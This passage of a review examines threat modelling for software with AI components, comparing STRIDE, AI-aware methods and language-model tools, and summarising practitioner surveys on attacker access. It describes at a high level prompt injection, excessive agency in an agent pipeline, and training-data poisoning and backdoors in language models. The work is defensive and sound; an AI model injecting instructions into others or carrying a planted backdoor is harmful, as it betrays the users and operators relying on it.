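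| Flaw in AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|
| Commands injected into the database | Covered |
| Exposed sensitive data and password reset | Covered |
| Badly configured storage accounts | Covered |
| Badly configured identities | Covered |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another user's browser) | Missed |
| Insecure direct object reference (changing an identifier gives access to someone else's record) | Missed |
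| Server-side request forgery (the server fetches an address of the attacker's choosing) | Missed |

None of the three missed flaws is related to AI. The second is the retailer's order-number mistake, and the third is the flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a video service. An engineer applying STRIDE by hand can find both under information disclosure by asking what the application checks before it responds. The test therefore shows the limits of one tool's library rather than of STRIDE. The same applies to the AI flaws, because a tool with a fixed library can't suggest prompt injection until somebody adds it.

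### What the coverage figures leave out

Adamov and colleagues were testing their own tool, ThreMoLIA, and they don't mention hiding from the expert which tool had produced each threat. If the expert knew, this could have affected the scores, because deciding whether a vague threat "describes" a particular flaw takes judgement.

They also didn't count false alarms. They argue that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, since there is no limit to the number of valid threats, and that ThreMoLIA has a step that removes invented ones. The first point is fair, because a threat model should include threats that the developers have already prevented. But two tools could both have 92% coverage when one produced 60 threats and the other 600, and the retailer would much prefer the first because somebody has to read the list.

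Tests on practice applications may also overstate a language model's ability. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 could have learned about them in training, and Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk. Renaming doesn't change the flaws themselves, which trainers choose because they are well known and worth teaching, and which OWASP's lists describe. A tool that applied every entry in those lists to every web page would do well here without analysing how the application works. It would probably do worse on a flaw peculiar to one business, such as the sales figures that could be submitted twice to win a holiday.

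Still, this is the most useful test for the retailer, because the flaws are real and anyone can repeat it with another method.

### Three AI-aware methods at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods designed for systems with AI parts on the business system they had diagrammed, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They searched the research literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and narrowed these to eight methods. They preferred methods that covered generative AI and that somebody had tested in a case study. STRIDE-AI was among the eight, but they classed it as a method for earlier machine learning. MAESTRO was not, as they considered only papers from established research venues. They chose these three:

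- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI assets, such as prompts, to the diagram and suggests threats from catalogues such as ATLAS.

The yardstick was the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of the main security risks in software that contains a language model. OWASP's top ten for agents is a separate list.

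| OWASP category | What it means | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input overrides the model's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or library is compromised | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data or the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
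| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its job requires | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its standing instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the store used to look up text for the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
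| Misinformation | People rely on false output | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine categories that applied, the first method covered three and the other two covered four each. All three methods missed the same five. Two of these, supply chain and excessive agency, describe much of what went wrong at Cline, where a job that only needed to sort issues could run any command.

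The analysis covered only the AI-assisted processes and the flows into and out of them, which may have hidden some threats. This limit could explain why the methods missed supply chain threats, since a compromised library would enter through the delivery pipeline. It is a weak explanation for missing improper output handling and excessive agency, because the flows out of an AI process and what the process itself may do were both within the analysis. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues add that none of the three methods gives analysts a way to draw outside libraries or containers, so a wider diagram might not have helped much with supply chain threats.

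The yardstick measures whether a method mentions a type of threat. Nobody established which of these flaws the company's system really had, so a method could score well by naming risks that don't matter there. *Why PHANTOM-B?*, a promotional page for a rival method, similarly objects that a general list of vulnerabilities can't show a team how its own design will fail. The objection is reasonable, although the page promotes its own list of eight threats as the alternative.

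### How plain STRIDE might have scored

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call STRIDE insufficient for generative AI, but they didn't run it on the company's system. Their scoring of the AI-as-a-Service framework, one of the AI-aware methods, hints at how STRIDE would have done. The framework has no entry for data poisoning, but they gave it credit because an analyst could find poisoning under "tampering". Plain STRIDE also includes tampering, along with information disclosure and denial of service, which correspond to the other two categories the framework covered. Scored as generously, plain STRIDE would have got three out of nine, the same as the framework.

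It might have scored higher. In the refund agent's threat model, prompt injection was classed as elevation of privilege, and excessive agency would be too. Whether a judge gave credit for these threats would depend on how specifically the analyst described them, and therefore on what the analyst already knew about language models.

The study also asked seven members of the company's development team to rate each method on seven points, including whether it found important threats, suggested clear responses and would take much effort to use. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. ADMIn did less well on several, perhaps because one of its three groups covers attacks on models and the company rents its models instead of building them. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour.

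The seven raters hadn't used any of the methods, so their ratings for effort are guesses. They based their ratings on a report that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list. Because they had just read the coverage results, their ratings can't independently confirm them. The written comments are more convincing. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The exercise evidently taught the team something, though a good talk on AI security might have done the same.

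### Language models against human analysts

Another way to score a tool is to compare the threats it suggests with those that people identify. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) did this for six tools that use language models. The researchers ran the tools on two systems that identify people by physical features such as a face or fingerprint, then compared the resulting 56 threat models with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts.

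Comparing thousands of pairs of threats by hand would take too long, so they automated it with a sentence transformer. This is a model that turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but threats with similar descriptions can need different responses. "An attacker reads a customer's order by stealing a password" and "An attacker reads a customer's order by changing its number" share most of their words, but better passwords won't fix the second.

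The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, and worst on expert-level threats. How people prompted the model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and the results were similar. The models quickly found plausible threats, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

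The tests measured different things, which may explain the gap between this result and ThreMoLIA's 92%. On a practice application, a tool can score well by naming well-known flaws. An expert's list also contains threats specific to the design, which are harder to get from a catalogue. However, a tool scored against an expert's list gets no credit for real threats that the expert missed. The study of 745 threats found some plausible ones that were not on its list. Newer models may also do better, and ThreMoLIA used a later one than o1 or o3.

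These scores don't show whether a developer could act on the output. In slides titled *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a useful description points to the design flaw, proposes a response, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system. "An attacker could access sensitive data" would count towards coverage of the retailer's order-number flaw, but a developer would find this much more useful: "The order page doesn't check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so anyone can read a stranger's address; add that check."

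### Knowledge or method?

Only one of these tests scored a classical tool on a system with AI parts. In that test, Microsoft's tool covered many of the familiar web and configuration flaws but none of the AI flaws. The tests of AI-aware methods did not compare them with a classical one, and the tests of STRIDE by hand used systems without AI. So none of these tests can resolve the dispute over whether an AI system needs a new method or whether STRIDE is enough for analysts who know about the new attacks.

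An experiment could separate the two with three groups of engineers and one application with known flaws, such as VulnBank:

| Group | Method | Briefing on AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE per element | No |
| 2 | STRIDE per element | Yes |
| 3 | An AI-aware method | Yes |

Comparing the first two groups would show how much the briefing helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the method adds. If the second and third groups did equally well, companies could keep their current method and spend the money on training. The researchers would have to count false alarms and hours as well as flaws covered. They would also need many more teams than the 2022 replication had, or have each team analyse two applications with different methods, so that differences between teams mattered less.

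The retailer can run a test that takes less work, using its own records. Over a year, testers, customers and security researchers will report flaws in its website and its refund agent. For each flaw, the team can check whether the threat model had already named it and, if not, whether the diagram lacked the affected element or nobody knew of the attack. A dozen flaws would be too few to reliably estimate the share the threat model catches, but they would show the team whether to improve its diagrams or its knowledge of attacks.

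## Surveys and interviews of practitioners

Researchers have to ask practitioners how companies do threat modelling, because tests on students or practice applications don't show this. Their samples are mostly small groups of volunteers, and many of the answers date from before AI agents were common.

### A comparison of professionals and students

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (February 2026) report two studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. For the first, they surveyed 12 people who worked in security or machine learning, recruited at a conference in March 2023 and through a university's alumni network. The ten-minute questionnaire covered respondents' backgrounds, the security problems they had met at work, and how much each STRIDE threat concerned them.

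Five of the 12 practitioners had come across a vulnerability in a machine learning project. The group worried most about information disclosure and tampering, and least about elevation of privilege and denial of service. That ranking looks dated, because prompt injection counts as elevation of privilege in the threat models of both the refund agent and Cline's pipeline.

The data don't support the main claim that people with a security education are more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Only 1 of the 7 people with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with 3 of the 5 without one.

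The statistics are also wrong. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the observed one. There are 792 ways to choose which 7 of the 12 people have the education, and 28 of them give the observed table. Kakkad and colleagues report the probability of that table alone:

28 / 792 = 0.035

The test also has to include the less likely tables, which account for 1, 7 and 21 ways:

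(28 + 1 + 7 + 21) / 792 = 0.072

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For education in privacy, they report 0.001, but their own formula gives 0.18 and the full test gives 0.73.

The second study gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two security puzzles, with 15 minutes for each. The harder one required them to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that the chatbot would misidentify a best-selling cookie. None succeeded, but this is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with weeks to work. The students also answered different questions from the professionals, so the results don't allow a direct comparison of the two groups, despite the paper's title.

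### Has awareness improved since 2020?

Kakkad and colleagues summarise the older interviews. Kumar and colleagues spoke to 28 organisations for a 2020 paper and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put getting the product to work first. Kakkad and colleagues put that study's sample at 72 people, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83 for what appears to be the same study.

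Studies over the next few years had more mixed results. In interviews at small companies, published in 2022, some practitioners thought attacks on models were important, while others didn't know about them or weren't concerned. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* surveyed 139 practitioners and found that some had already encountered real cases of evasion and poisoning.

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace surveyed 1,540 security staff in 14 countries, most of them in leadership roles, in October and November 2025. Of these, 92% were concerned about the use of AI agents across the workforce, and 44% were very or extremely concerned about outside language models such as ChatGPT. Darktrace sells security products, and its question measured concern rather than understanding of attacks such as prompt injection.

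The early interviews were about skills and the later survey was about concern, so comparing them can't show whether the low awareness of 2020 has gone. There are signs that practice has fallen behind concern. *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), from HiddenLayer, another company that sells protection, draws on a survey of more than 500 security professionals. It describes many security programmes as still built for static models, with uneven adversarial testing. In the small-company study, prompt injection still surprised at least one of the seven developers surveyed.

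### The attackers that researchers assume

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether real systems give outsiders the access that attack experiments assume. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI answered some or all of an anonymous 43-question survey. About half had models in production. The questions included whether an outsider could reach the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain its weights.

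The study examined six attacks, five of which are already in the retailer's threat model. The sixth, attribute inference, uses a model's weights to work out a general property of the training data, such as the share of customers who are women.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems gave it to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
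| Evasion, with knowledge of the weights | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without the weights | Inputs and outputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

A quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions blank, so the true shares could be higher.

Every attack was possible somewhere, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. Of the poisoning papers they compared, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and 3 assumed more. In practice, companies tended to take either a large part of their data from public sources or none. This mismatch matters less now that Souly and colleagues have planted a backdoor with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the data.

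The mismatch over queries is smaller than it looks. Of 40 papers on model extraction, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and only 12.2% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most either allowed no queries, allowed fewer than 100 or set no limit. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more:

7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6% = 24.1%

These shares are for systems that allowed 1,000 to 100,000 queries, more than 100,000 queries, and unlimited queries. An attack that needs a supposedly unrealistic number of queries would therefore have been possible against about a quarter of the systems.

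The figures for training data have the opposite problem, because they depend on what respondents noticed. Customers write half of every ticket in the retailer's archive, but its team would probably answer that outsiders can't reach the training data, since only staff can open the archive. About 17% of respondents who said their training data was closed to outsiders took more than half of it from public sources, where a stranger may be able to change it before collection. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, which could contain a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be higher than people reported.

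They give a margin of error of about 6%, which follows from the sample size:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 271) = 6%

That formula assumes a random sample. The respondents were volunteers from social media, online communities and personal contacts, and three-quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe. The margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that people who volunteer run different systems from people who don't.

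### What chat, retrieval and agents have changed

Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many product teams now start from a model somebody else trained. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how teams evaluate such products, reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build on existing models through prompts and product integration. Six worked on question answering and retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Four worked on dialogue.

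The table applies the 2023 assumptions to these newer systems. This is an inference from how the systems work, and nobody has measured it here.

| Assumption | More realistic now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can send inputs and read outputs | Yes | A public chat service has to accept strangers' questions |
| They can send thousands of queries | Sometimes | It depends on the limits for each account and how easily someone can open another |
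| They know the weights | Sometimes | Anyone can download an open base model, but not a rented one |
| They can alter the training data | Only in some systems | The company has to train on text that outsiders write |

Retrieval and agents also expose systems to indirect prompt injection, which the six attacks don't describe well. The attacker needs no access to the training data and may never see the output. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a system like this, in which customers' emails reach language models that the company rents. In 2023, 7.4% of Grosse's respondents let outsiders send inputs but gave them no access to outputs, weights or training data. Grosse and colleagues called for more research on attackers with so little access, and indirect prompt injection now seems to be another reason to do it.

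Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, reviewed 52 papers on threats, of which 30 concerned models, 15 data and only 7 the surrounding software. A refund tool with too many permissions is an example of a threat in the surrounding software.

### Who holds which half of the knowledge

At the retailer, a data scientist knows that the training job reads the ticket archive, and a security engineer knows that customers are untrusted. The team needs both facts to see that a customer can poison the model, but neither person has a reason to mention what they know unless they look at the diagram together.

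The interviews suggest that gaps in knowledge of machine learning security are common among practitioners. Kumar and colleagues found skill gaps among both machine learning engineers and incident responders. In the small companies studied in 2022, practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. A 2023 study, whose title includes the quotation "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", found in 21 interviews that practitioners had too little exposure to these attacks and the tools for studying them.

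An interview with one person can't show what that person's colleagues know. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of how companies adopt agents, is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, so most companies had only one representative. The researchers warn against treating these accounts as complete descriptions of a company's practice. The same caution applies to findings of low awareness. A data scientist who has never heard of STRIDE may have a colleague who uses it every week, in which case the company needs the two to talk more than it needs a training course.

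Respondents in Kakkad and colleagues' study suggested hiring experts, training machine learning engineers and having AI teams work with security teams. But 10 of the 12 respondents had worked in machine learning and 9 in security. At least 7 had therefore worked in both, which makes the group an unusual one to ask about a gap between the two fields.

It is also unclear how much practitioners' knowledge of AI security affects the access their systems give to outsiders. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between the two among their respondents. They infer that security isn't a main influence on these choices and that regulation is needed, but their evidence doesn't support going that far. They ran 56 tests with a strict significance threshold of 0.0009, which could hide modest effects. A company that sells a public chatbot also has to accept questions from strangers, however much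 its engineers know about security.

### Who takes part, and how often they revise

*Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) is the best account of who does threat modelling, though it isn't about AI. The researchers interviewed 13 people at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre paid for the study and supplied the contacts, and the researchers sought people directly involved in threat modelling. They give no percentages because the sample is too small.

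Developers were the most prominent participants. Security staff had usually introduced the practice, about five years earlier, and most of those who took an active role had experience testing systems by attacking them. Many interviewees wanted developers to choose threat modelling because they found it useful, and expected people to treat it as a formality if management imposed it. This view is hard to reconcile with official guidance that requires threat modelling, although a requirement may at least get a team to try it.

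Interviews and surveys give different impressions of the methods practitioners use. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 interviewees described threat modelling as their main way of designing security, but often in a lightweight form without a method such as STRIDE. Only five, in regulated fields such as cars and medicine, mentioned formal methods. Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, which surveyed more than 60 organisations, found that 88% use STRIDE.

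The sample probably explains much of this difference. Threat Modeling Connect is a community for people interested in the practice, backed by IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling software. Its members are more likely than most engineers to know the method's name. Most of the companies also combined STRIDE with parts of at least three other methods, so "using STRIDE" may only mean keeping its six threat categories in mind. Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* reports that 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source for identifying threats, which suggests that many of the STRIDE users don't rely mainly on a diagram.

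Teams that depend on cloud providers often limit their threat modelling to checking whether the provider's security features are sufficient, according to the 2025 interviews. A team that rents a language model may be tempted to do the same. The provider can protect the model's weights and make the model harder to fool, but it can't know that a retailer's refund tool should check warehouse records.

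There is little evidence on how teams revise their threat models. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports on a survey of security practitioners at medium-sized and large software organisations. Fewer than half did formal threat modelling on every release, while 68% did it when gathering requirements. Security Compass sells threat modelling tools, and smaller companies may do less. Gartner's *An Introduction to Threat Modeling Best Practices* (2024) says that development teams are confused about when to draft or update a threat model, which may partly explain why many don't do it on every release. Teams that do could still miss a changed prompt or a retrained model if they don't count either as a release.

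### What adoption costs

The Dutch interviewees had trouble limiting the scope of threat modelling, finding documentation, extending the practice to more teams and following up on results. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) report the same problems in the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. One organisation hired an outside expert to introduce the practice, and an employee shadowed the expert for three months. A small company could find such an arrangement harder to afford than any software.

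Follow-up takes less effort but often doesn't happen. According to Threat Modeling Connect, 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management. A manager who never sees the results has little reason to give the team time to repeat the exercise.

AI teams also worry that security measures will make the product worse. When Kakkad and colleagues asked whether such measures would most affect a model's accuracy, speed or overall performance, about two-thirds of the 12 respondents chose accuracy. The worry is reasonable, since the defences on the pedestrian detector slightly raised its miss rate under ordinary conditions. But some defences, such as having a refund tool check the warehouse records, leave the model's accuracy unchanged.

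The developers at the small company wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their existing ticketing system. They did not ask for a new method. The retailer could provide most of this by giving each unresolved threat a ticket and a named owner. It would still have to set aside time for the data scientist and the security engineer to look at the diagram together.
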